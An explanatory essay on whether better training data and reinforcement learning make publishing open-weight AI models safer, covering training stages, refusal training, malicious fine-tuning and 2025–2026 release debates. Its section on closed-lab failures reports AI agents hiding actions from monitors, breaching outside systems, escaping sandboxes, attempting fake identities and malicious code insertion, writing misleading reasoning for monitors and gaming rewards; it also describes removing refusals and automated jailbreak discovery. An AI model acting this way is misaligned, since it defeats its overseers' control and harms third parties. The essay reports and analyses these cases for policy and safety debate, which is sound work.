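# Whether better datasets and early reinforcement learning make open release of capable AI models safer

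## What open release means and how training shapes a model

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's app or programming interface, if at all. People have disagreed about whether open or closed models are safer since at least 2019, when the American company OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

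Some people argue that with good enough training data and reinforcement learning, publishing a capable model's weights could be safer than keeping the model behind a company's interface. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives scores, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Others answer that publication raises the risk of misuse however well the developer trained the model, because anyone can alter a published copy and nobody can recall it. Judging between these views requires knowing what a developer gives up by publishing weights and what training does to them.

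Today's language models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between units. During training, an algorithm adjusts these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. The largest Llama 2 model, which Meta published in 2023, has 70 billion weights, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Nobody can find a dangerous fact by reading the weights, so developers change a model mostly by training it further.

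"Open source" is usually too generous a term for these models, though many people use it. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach licences that restrict use. The older literature uses the term more loosely. For example, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) applies "open-source" to any model that the public can freely obtain, whatever the licence.

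### From internal use to free download

Developers can give others different levels of access to a model. The levels in the table follow a scale from Bengio and colleagues, and the last column adds how the developer can still control the model at each level.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
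| App or website | Send requests through one product | Screen requests and answers, close accounts, update filters, withdraw the model |
| Programming interface | Build the model into their own products | The same, and review those products before launch |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own examples | The same, and inspect the examples, since the training runs on the developer's machines |
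| Downloadable weights | Run, copy, modify and share the model | Publish a new version; enforce a licence in court |
| Weights, data and training code | All of that, and study or repeat the training | The same as for weights alone |

OpenAI's first programming interface is an example of the middle rows. When OpenAI (2020) offered GPT-3 through it, businesses had to request access, and staff reviewed each proposed product before it went live, asking how open-ended the product was, how risky it was, and who would use it. The company promised to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or radicalization. It also recommended constraints, including content filters, limits on output length, and a human in the loop.

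Publishing a model's weights ends nearly all of the developer's control over its use. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what a developer can do before that point (update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use, shut the system down) and concludes that none of it remains possible afterwards. A filter is usually a separate program that checks requests to the model or the answers it returns, and a person running a private copy can leave it out. The developer can't monitor that person's requests, because they never reach its machines, or revoke access, because a private copy needs no account. A corrected version protects only those who install it, and as Seger and colleagues point out, a malicious user has good reason not to. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can still take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues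 consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, though determined people can find a copy elsewhere.

Neither fully open nor fully closed release is as absolute as it sounds. A model that anyone may download can be too large for most people to run. Kimi (2026), the brand under which Moonshot publishes its models, recommends 64 or more AI chips for K3, so many users will reach it through a hosting company that can screen their requests. Thieves could steal a closed model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's ability without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which developers call distillation.

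Still, the developer of an open model cannot correct a mistake after release. Any protection meant to stay with the model has to be in the weights before the first download, so training has to provide it.

### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. This stage takes the most computation, and the largest Llama 2 model alone took about 1.7 million hours of processor time. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but tends to continue a text where a user might want an answer.

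Mid-training continues training on selected data, often with longer documents. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, was trained on about 5 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 0.6 trillion in mid-training. During mid-training, the developers also increased the length of text it could handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and its skill at particular tasks. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and continues with reinforcement learning.

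In a single reinforcement learning step, a model might receive the question "What is 17 × 24?" and produce four different attempts, because it picks its words partly by chance. One attempt gives the correct answer, 408, and the other three give 398. A checking program gives the correct attempt 1 point and the others 0, so the average score is 0.25. The correct attempt scored 0.75 above the average, so the algorithm shifts the weights to make it more probable. Each wrong attempt scored 0.25 below, so the algorithm makes it somewhat less probable. The change in the weights is proportional to the sum, over all attempts, of (r − r̄) ∇ log p, where r is an attempt's score, r̄ is the average score, and ∇ log p is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that attempt's probability. One large step might raise the model's chance of answering correctly from 25 to 29 percent, and after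 many thousands of steps the model regularly gets right what it used to get right only occasionally.

The method needs variety. Had all four attempts been the same, none would have beaten the average and the weights would not have changed. *K2-Horizon* reports this kind of problem in its smallest model, whose outputs lost their variety during mathematics training. Engineers call this failure entropy collapse. The developers responded by alternating rounds of mathematics with rounds of coding.

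A program can check arithmetic, but it cannot so easily check whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so developers used human judgement for that. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains how the company did this for InstructGPT, a retrained GPT-3. Paid labelers wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its outputs for the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher.

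Suppose the scorer gives a point when the model declines a request for nerve gas instructions. Training then updates the weights the same way as in the 17 × 24 example, and the model learns to decline such requests more often. This is called refusal training, and no step in it removes knowledge of chemistry from the weights.

### What a model knows, what it can do and what it will do

It helps to distinguish a model's knowledge, ability and willingness, where "willingness" is shorthand for how it tends to respond to requests. For example, a model may contain the information that a buffer overflow is a flaw in which excess input overwrites a program's memory. It also needs ability to find such a flaw in unfamiliar software and write a working attack over hours of trial and error. A model that can do all this may still refuse a stranger's request to do it.

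A model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. The direct way to limit it is data filtering, which means removing chosen material, such as text on biological weapons, before the model trains on it. But "better datasets" need not be filtered this way. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the company built GPT-2's dataset from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, if the link had earned at least three points from other users. Touvron and colleagues left out certain sites full of personal information and gave extra weight to factual sources. These choices served quality, accuracy and privacy, but a dataset can be excellent by those standards and still contain a good deal of hazardous science.

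Models become more capable at every stage of training, and post-training now accounts for much of the gain. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can verify the result, is part of this trend. So only some reinforcement learning is safety training. Developers can use it to make a model refuse to help with attacks, but also to make it a much better programmer, which is most of what an attacker wants.

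Changing what a model is willing to do takes less compute and data than building its capabilities. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's human-feedback training used less than 2 percent of the compute and data used in pretraining, and suggested that the process mainly "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The company also reported that a model trained to follow instructions more faithfully may become more likely to follow harmful ones, unless it learns to refuse them, and described reliable refusal as an open research problem.

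These differences in cost matter for open release because anyone who downloads a model gets the result of pretraining for free and pays only for the cheaper training that follows. Malicious fine-tuning is further training of a released model to remove its restraint or add harmful ability. In the simplest case, it repeats the refusal exercise with the scores reversed. If the model never learned the knowledge an attacker wants, the attacker must first obtain that knowledge and then teach it to the model. Much of the disagreement over trained safeguards is about how hard it is to remove restraint and how hard it is to add missing knowledge.

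### Two meanings of "early reinforcement learning"

In its historical sense, early reinforcement learning means the first generation of reinforcement learning on language models, from about 2017 to 2022. OpenAI traces its work to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences, and InstructGPT came at the end of this period. The training scores came from people's judgements, and developers mainly wanted models that were more helpful and truthful and less toxic.

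In the other sense, reinforcement learning is early if it starts during pretraining or mid-training, while the model is still acquiring most of what it knows. Restraint learned then might be harder to remove later. InstructGPT provides no evidence for or against this, because its reinforcement learning came last and was applied to a finished GPT-3. The claim that early methods worked well and the claim that early placement makes restraint durable therefore need separate evidence.

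### Training and release decisions, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, with no reinforcement learning. In February 2019 it published a much smaller version while it considered the risk of deceptive and abusive text. It then adopted staged release, widening access in steps and gathering evidence between them. OpenAI released the full weights that November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda.

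When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through an interface. It said that it needed revenue, that such a large model was difficult to run, and that being able to respond to misuse made an interface feel "inherently safer". InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, became the default on that interface in January 2022. OpenAI's customers therefore first used models trained this way within a closed system that had content filters, product reviews and monitoring.

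In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 as both a base model and a chat version trained with human feedback. Meta (2023) argued that openness was safer because many developers could test the models and fix problems quickly. Touvron and colleagues had put the chat version through safety tuning and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They delayed the 34-billion-weight size because they had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. A user who wanted Llama 2 without the chat version's safety tuning could use a public base model instead of having to remove the tuning.

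Two releases in 2025 narrowed the gap with closed models. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which solves problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. Bengio and colleagues judge it comparable to OpenAI's closed o1 on several benchmarks. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after fine-tuning them adversarially to see what a malicious user might achieve.

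Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its app and API in July 2026 and promised to release the weights by July 27. It released them that day, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Kimi attributed the interval to technical coordination with hosting partners and software maintainers, although the order resembles a staged release. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), identifies reinforcement learning as a main feature of post-training.

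Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, did delay a release on safety grounds in 2026. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skills, but published the weights of a 320-billion-parameter relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence.

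## The case that good training makes open release safer than keeping models closed

When Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, it acted on the common assumption that a capable model becomes more dangerous once anyone can download it. The opposing argument accepts that the developer loses control at that point, but holds that a well-trained model has little need of control. It has four premises and a conclusion:

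1. Training data and reinforcement learning determine what a model knows and how it behaves, so a developer who does both well can produce a safe model.
2. This safety is in the weights, so it travels with every copy.
3. A model that is safe in every copy needs no gatekeeper to screen requests or close accounts.
4. Publishing the weights lets outsiders inspect the model and spreads power over AI more widely.
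5. Publication therefore lowers total risk.

The first three premises are about misuse, while the fourth is about harms that come from keeping models closed. A simple inequality shows how they combine. Let M be the expected harm from misuse, F the expected harm from flaws that nobody catches in time, and C the expected harm from concentrated power. Open release is safer when

M(open) − M(closed) < [F(closed) − F(open)] + [C(closed) − C(open)]

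Open release is safer than keeping a model closed if it prevents more harm than it causes through extra misuse. If good training keeps the extra misuse near zero, even modest benefits from openness are enough. If it doesn't, open release can still be safer, but the benefits have to be large. No one can yet measure these harms in a common unit, so people mostly argue about their size from examples.

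### Who holds which part

No single author appears to have made the whole argument. Advocates of open models hold different parts of it, and some reject the rest.

Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, comes closest to making this case in full. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) argued that the law should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on good evidence. Brooks lists scrubbed datasets and trained refusals among the safeguards, along with measures that others can take. Companies that deploy a model can filter prompts, banks can block suspicious payments, and sellers of fertilizer or synthetic biology services can control what a would-be weapon maker buys. On this view, the developer does not need to control access to a model because others can still block misuse after its release.

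Brooks does not think training is enough by itself. Brooks concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one, and that users can undo refusals "sometimes with trivial ease". The essay also acknowledges that access restrictions and filters at OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, measurably lower risk in several categories. Brooks argues that the benefits of publication are still worth the extra misuse it causes.

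In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Simon Hedlin (2026) puts more weight on training, but mostly on methods that developers have yet to work out. Hedlin wants the United States to find ways to remove dangerous capabilities from open models and to build guardrails that users cannot easily strip out. American releases would then spread these safeguards around the world, much as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to laboratories that deliver open models meeting set performance and safety standards. Hedlin acknowledges that users can often remove today's guardrails easily and that developers cannot recall a downloaded model.

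The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, gives the clearest statement of the idea that safety should come from training. In *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024), Ai2 sets the goal of designing safety into every stage of development, from data through to training and evaluation. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that released the open-weight model Inkling in 2026, shares this hope but is more cautious about the method. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company describes safe open models as public goods, but it calls curating pretraining data to reduce dangerous capabilities "an active research question rather than an established solution".

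The benefits of openness have the most prominent backing. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that reports of a renewed push in Washington to ban Chinese models had appeared four days before the letter. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with organising the letter and reports that it had 235 signatories by early August. The signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They admit that developers cannot control weights once released, and that modified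 versions are hard to trace or reverse. They do not claim that good data or reinforcement learning makes a model safe to publish.

Many of these advocates have money at stake. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains whenever people use another model, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes. Brooks used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. Opponents have money at stake too. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold, and a strong free alternative would push their prices down.

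Still, a company's business does not fully predict its position. Axios reported that OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, although both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) also wrote that such models are a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. This is close to the conclusion of the argument for open release, but it adds a condition. The disagreement is largely about whether a developer can meet that condition with a highly capable model, and whether the model will still meet it after other people have modified it.

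### A claim about the past and a claim about the present

The argument can mean that open release would have been safer at some past date, or that it would be safer now. Evidence for one claim does not support the other.

One could argue that OpenAI should have published InstructGPT's weights in January 2022. The model could do little harm by today's standards, and outside researchers would have had a model trained on human feedback about 18 months before Meta released Llama 2. As late as August 2025, Brooks wrote that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", citing that year's *International AI Safety Report*, which had found AI's real-world effect on cyberattacks and on making pathogens unclear.

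Even if publication in 2022 would have done little harm, good training might not have been the reason. OpenAI trained GPT-2 without reinforcement learning and had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full model. A weak model can be fairly harmless however its developer trained it. Showing that training made the difference would require comparing two equally capable models, one trained well and one badly, after both had been public for some time. The comparison would also have to include later harm, because anyone who downloaded a model in 2022 can alter it with the methods of 2026, although an attacker would now have much better models to start from.

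The claim now has to hold for far more capable models, and at least for hacking, "negligible advantages" is no longer a good description of what they offer. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability.

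Keeping models closed has also become more dangerous, since a company that alone controls a very capable model has more power than one that controlled GPT-3. Someone could accept the historical claim but reject the present one because misuse has become so much more harmful. Someone could also consistently think that the training methods of 2022 were too crude to rely on but that current ones are good enough. That second position depends on experiments with filtered data and altered weights, since the record of past releases cannot settle it.

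### Concentration of power

Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a few companies and cannot inspect, adapt or control those tools. Thinking Machines Lab worries more that if only a few laboratories know how to train and deploy strong models, everyone else will become less able to understand or govern the technology. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* adds that having only a few closed models creates single points of failure.

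In June 2026, for example, the US government pulled Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, as Constantin (2026) recalls in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. One decision in Washington interrupted a product that customers had built on, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running. But this is also why opponents of open release value closed models, since someone can switch one off if it turns out to be dangerous.

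Companies may soon share even less than they do now. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate inside both companies about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. If companies keep their best models for internal use, the public loses paid access as well as the weights, and a few companies gain a large lead in science and engineering. Mills reports that some people favour a compromise in which companies keep the models but let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

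It is less clear how widely publishing models would spread this power. Downloading Kimi K3 costs nothing, but most people lack the hardware to run it. Brooks counts more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Many people adapt open models when they can, but these users depend on three companies' decisions to publish. Brooks concedes that the few firms able to afford frontier training may be willing to share the results only for a time.

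Publication also gives weights to people and governments that already have great power. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. An American developer can suspend access for a user such as the People's Liberation Army, as Brooks notes, but it cannot do so after publishing the weights. Hedlin replies that holding back American models would not stop anyone from getting open models, because most of the capable ones are already Chinese. Other countries would adopt those, and the United States would have less influence over how safe they are. This is a good reason for America to publish models roughly as capable as the Chinese ones, but a much weaker reason to publish models well ahead of them, which would give every government an ability that none could previously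 download.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

People who use a closed model through its API see little more than its answers. Researchers who have the weights can measure the model's internal activity as it answers, repeat tests on a version that never changes, and train the model further to see what it learns easily. They can use this access to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and to check the developer's own test results.

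Ai2 argues that without such access outsiders can never really learn what a model knows. When they find a way around a closed model's safeguards, they report it to the company, which may or may not act, and they can't see what it does. Ai2 compares the resulting fixes to "band-aids" because each one covers a narrow behaviour and often does not last. It instead publishes its own models, data and safety tools. One of these tools, WildTeaming, collects the tricks people use to get past a model's refusals and reproduces them automatically. It finds up to 4.5 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier systems. Ai2 used it to build a public set of 262,000 safety training examples that any developer can train on, including developers of closed models.

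However, Ai2 is defending something more open than most open-weight releases, since it publishes the pretraining data, training code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. A Taiwanese technology writer who posts as knightmare (2026) makes the same distinction in *開放權重之爭* (roughly, "the dispute over open weights"), arguing that open doesn't necessarily mean transparent. People who can download a model's weights may still not know where its data came from, how its developer trained it or how thoroughly anyone tested it.

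The argument for open release starts from good training data, but outsiders can't fully check that data from the weights alone. If a developer claims to have removed all detailed text about a certain pathogen before pretraining, an outsider with the weights can question the model about the pathogen, or fine-tune it on a little of the missing material to see how quickly it learns. These tests are useful for measuring what the model can do, but they can't show how many documents the filter missed, or whether the model answers badly because it lacks the knowledge or because the tester asked the wrong way. An outsider with the dataset could search it for the missed documents. Thinking Machines Lab goes too far when it says that open weights make a developer's choices "inspectable", because the weights expose only part of the results of those choices.

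Few people can inspect a very large model. knightmare notes that inspection is expensive and that publishing something does not mean anyone understands it. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, and a researcher needs a cluster of AI chips to run experiments on the weights. This weakens the comparison with open-source software that the letter's signatories rely on. A programmer can read a program's source code, find the faulty line and send in a correction, but nobody can do the same with a model's weights.

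Outsiders can also examine a model that its developer has not published. Thinking Machines Lab gave four outside organisations access to Inkling before its release so that they could test it for misuse, weapons knowledge and scheming, among other things. A developer that keeps its models closed can arrange the same testing, but it chooses the testers and decides how much they see. Researchers who have downloaded a model can study it without anyone's permission.

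### Failures inside closed laboratories

Advocates of open release need to show only that published models are safer than closed ones, not that they are safe in absolute terms. In 2026, closed laboratories had trouble with their monitoring, their security and the behaviour of their own models, which gave these advocates plenty of evidence to cite.

In October METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published the results of a pilot exercise to find weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), the researchers found an exploit that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor. They also found that the company's coding agents had a possible way around their safety restrictions, which would have let an agent do anything on the computer that its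 user could do. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not verified this.

METR's findings undercut the idea that a model is under control because it runs on its developer's machines. They are less informative about misuse by customers, because METR tested the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents, not the filters that screen the public's requests. Outsiders also found these problems without OpenAI publishing any weights. They needed access to the company's systems, which a downloaded model would not have given them.

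A closed model's safeguards also depend on nobody stealing the weights. Cathedral, a new cybersecurity company, said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software Anthropic used and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that it had cut off the access the day it happened. Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said its model weights, source code and users' conversations were not compromised, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications. Both companies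 have an interest in how serious the breach appears, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic benefits from reassuring people.

The intrusion is evidence that a leading laboratory's office systems were vulnerable, but only weak evidence that its weights were. Even a successful theft would not clearly justify publishing the weights, because a thief might pass them to one government or one criminal group, whereas publication gives them to every such group and to everyone trying to stop them. The risk of theft favours publication only if developers should expect to lose the weights anyway and defenders would gain more from a public copy than the additional attackers would.

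The laboratories' own models caused more serious trouble, reaching other people's computers even though the weights stayed with the laboratories. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists similar cases. OpenAI's agents breached internal systems during testing and hacked into Hugging Face, and Meta reported that a model had escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into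 an open-source project.

Mills found that by November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Sources told Mills that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which advocates of openness could cite in support of their case.

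But releasing a model would not fix any of this. Whatever makes a model break out of a sandbox is in its weights, so every copy has it, just as every copy has the model's trained restraint. A laboratory that catches its own model breaking out can stop the test and retrain the model, but it can't do that for copies on other people's machines. The idea of release did not reassure the employees in Mills's account, who were debating whether to keep the models internal or stop training new ones.

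Their reports also count against the premise that good training reliably produces a safe model. Mills names reinforcement learning as one source of the problem, because more capable models get better at gaming their rewards and will bypass guardrails if cheating leads to a higher score. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the field has no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The historical claim is somewhat easier to defend than the present one, because InstructGPT had fewer opportunities to cheat. Its training rewarded single answers that people preferred and did not involve long tasks on a computer.

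Openness can still help with misaligned behaviour, because researchers outside the laboratories can study reward gaming and hidden reasoning in open models. A less capable model may be enough for much of that work, so developers may not need to release the model that broke out of its test environment.

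## The case that open release raises misuse risk however a model is trained

Someone can grant that openness spreads power and helps researchers, and still think that publishing a capable model makes misuse more likely. In symbols, M(open) is greater than M(closed), where M is the expected harm from misuse, and good training does not close the gap. The argument goes like this:

1. Safeguards outside the model, such as filters and account checks, stop working when someone runs the model without them.
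2. Further training can remove safeguards inside the weights, for far less than the original training cost.
3. A developer cannot see what people do with private copies, so it cannot notice misuse and respond.
4. A developer cannot take the weights back after discovering a mistake.
5. The harm depends mainly on the few people most determined to cause it, and they will take the trouble to remove safeguards.
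6. The methods that make a model behave better usually also make it more capable, so an altered copy is more dangerous.
7. Publishing a capable model therefore adds to misuse risk even if its developer trained it well.

Advocates of openness such as Brooks concede much of this and mostly dispute how much harm follows. The conclusion is also fairly narrow, because a release that slightly increases misuse could still prevent more harm of other kinds.

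Seger and colleagues made most of this case in 2023, when the danger was largely a prediction. They thought that the models of the time were arguably not capable enough to cause the most extreme harms, and that open-sourcing had so far done more good than harm, but they expected the balance to shift. Programmers can usually fix flaws they find in ordinary software, but flaws in a model take longer to study and often have no simple fix. They also warned that a model that behaved safely while closed may not do so after release, because people can then change it. They concluded that some future models would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially", though this might change as society grew more resilient.

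### Misuse that nobody sees

In comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration on models with widely available weights, OpenAI (2024) gave an example of what monitoring can achieve. Working with Microsoft, the company had detected state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations, studied their activity, and disrupted it. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, and OpenAI would not have seen what they were doing.

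The example shows that monitoring can work, but not how often, because OpenAI could count only the hackers it caught. OpenAI also wrote in the same comment that even its most capable models were not especially risky, so stopping these hackers may not have prevented much harm. Monitoring is more useful when the model is better at hacking.

Hosting a model also lets its developer see how people use it. OpenAI argued that laboratory research cannot predict every form of abuse, and that it had often fixed problems found after launch in ways that would have been impossible had the weights been public. The developer of an open model learns of misuse only if a victim, a researcher or the police trace it back to the model. This makes the good record of past open releases harder to interpret. OpenAI saw no strong evidence that people were misusing GPT-2, but anyone running it privately could have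 misused it without OpenAI knowing.

### A mistake that lasts

Developers are also finding it harder to know before release what their models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A company that keeps its weights private can respond to such doubts with a strict filter and adjust it as it learns more. It cannot control filters on copies of published weights that others run, so it has to judge the risk correctly before publishing them.

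Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in Washington that a "rogue model" was now permanently out of use, according to notes reproduced in thezvi's newsletter, *AI #179 Part 2*. Nobody could give that assurance about an openly released model with thousands of downloads.

Irreversibility also matters for proposals to slow AI down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then global coordination.

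The essay's plan concerns the pace of development, but its benefits depend on developers still controlling their models. If researchers discover a better safeguard in 2027, a company can add it to the models on its own servers but not to copies that people downloaded in 2026.

However, an irreversible release does no harm if the model is harmless in every form people can give it. This is a good reply to the misuse argument when the model is weak. It would also be one if a developer could remove a dangerous ability so thoroughly that attackers could not easily restore it. It doesn't help much when the model keeps the ability and has only learned to refuse. The relevant test is therefore how the model behaves after it has been altered. In 2024, OpenAI recommended that developers test open models against a reasonable range of changes a malicious party could make, including fine-tuning.

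OpenAI also expected today's most advanced abilities to spread widely in the end, whatever any one company did. If so, keeping a model closed only delays their spread. The delay could still be valuable, but mostly if people use it to prepare. For example, power grid operators could use the same model to repair their systems before attackers get it, or companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening.

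### Why a few determined people matter so much

Most people who download a model never try to remove its refusals, but a single person who succeeds can share the result. Suppose 500 skilled people each have a 1 percent chance of removing a model's refusals and posting the altered weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 99.3 percent (1 − 0.99^500). After that, people with no skill in training models can download the altered version.

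With a closed model, each attacker has to get past the company. People share tricks for doing this, but once the company learns of a trick, it can block it for everyone at once. When an attacker's improvement to an open model spreads, the developer can release a correction but can't make anyone use it.

The people who matter most are those who could do serious damage with an altered copy of a model but not without one. These are not always the most determined people. A large intelligence service, for example, may be able to break into a network without any published model, so giving it one changes little. Many scams and much harassment come from people who would use whatever version was easiest to find, and refusals in the standard version probably stop some of them. The case that open release raises misuse risk however a model is trained is strongest for rare harms so large that a single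 success would outweigh thousands of smaller harms prevented.

### How better training can make an altered copy worse

Suppose a model's potential for misuse equals its ability to help with harm multiplied by the share of harmful requests it answers. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes an attacker has removed all of the model's refusals.

| Model | Ability to help with harm | Harmful requests answered | Misuse potential when closed | Misuse potential when open and altered |
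|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crudely trained | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Well trained | 40 | 5% | 2 | 40 |

The well-trained model is safer than the crude one when both are available only through an interface, but four times as dangerous once both are public and altered. Publication adds 38 points of misuse potential to the well-trained model and 5 to the crude one.

Better training can plausibly make a model more useful for misuse. Reinforcement learning on code teaches a model to keep working at a problem, notice its errors and try again, which also helps with breaking into a computer. Training on human preferences makes a model better at doing what people ask, and OpenAI found with InstructGPT that this could include harmful requests. A model that has learned chemistry from accurate textbooks will also give fewer wrong answers to someone trying to make a poison than one that learned it from internet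 forums.

The argument that better training raises misuse risk is convincing for general improvements in skill, but it does not cover every kind of training. A developer can train a model to refuse more requests without making it any more capable, and data filtering aims to lower the ability itself in a chosen field. In the table, filtering would reduce the 40, while refusal training would not change it. The assumption that attackers can remove all restraint may also be too pessimistic. If removing it took millions of dollars, or ruined the model's other abilities, the last column would overstate the danger.

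### What Amodei accepts and what Amodei opposes

Amodei is a prominent critic of the case for open release, but he does not hold the strongest opposing view. His position became clearer in July 2026, when the US government was considering how to respond to Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

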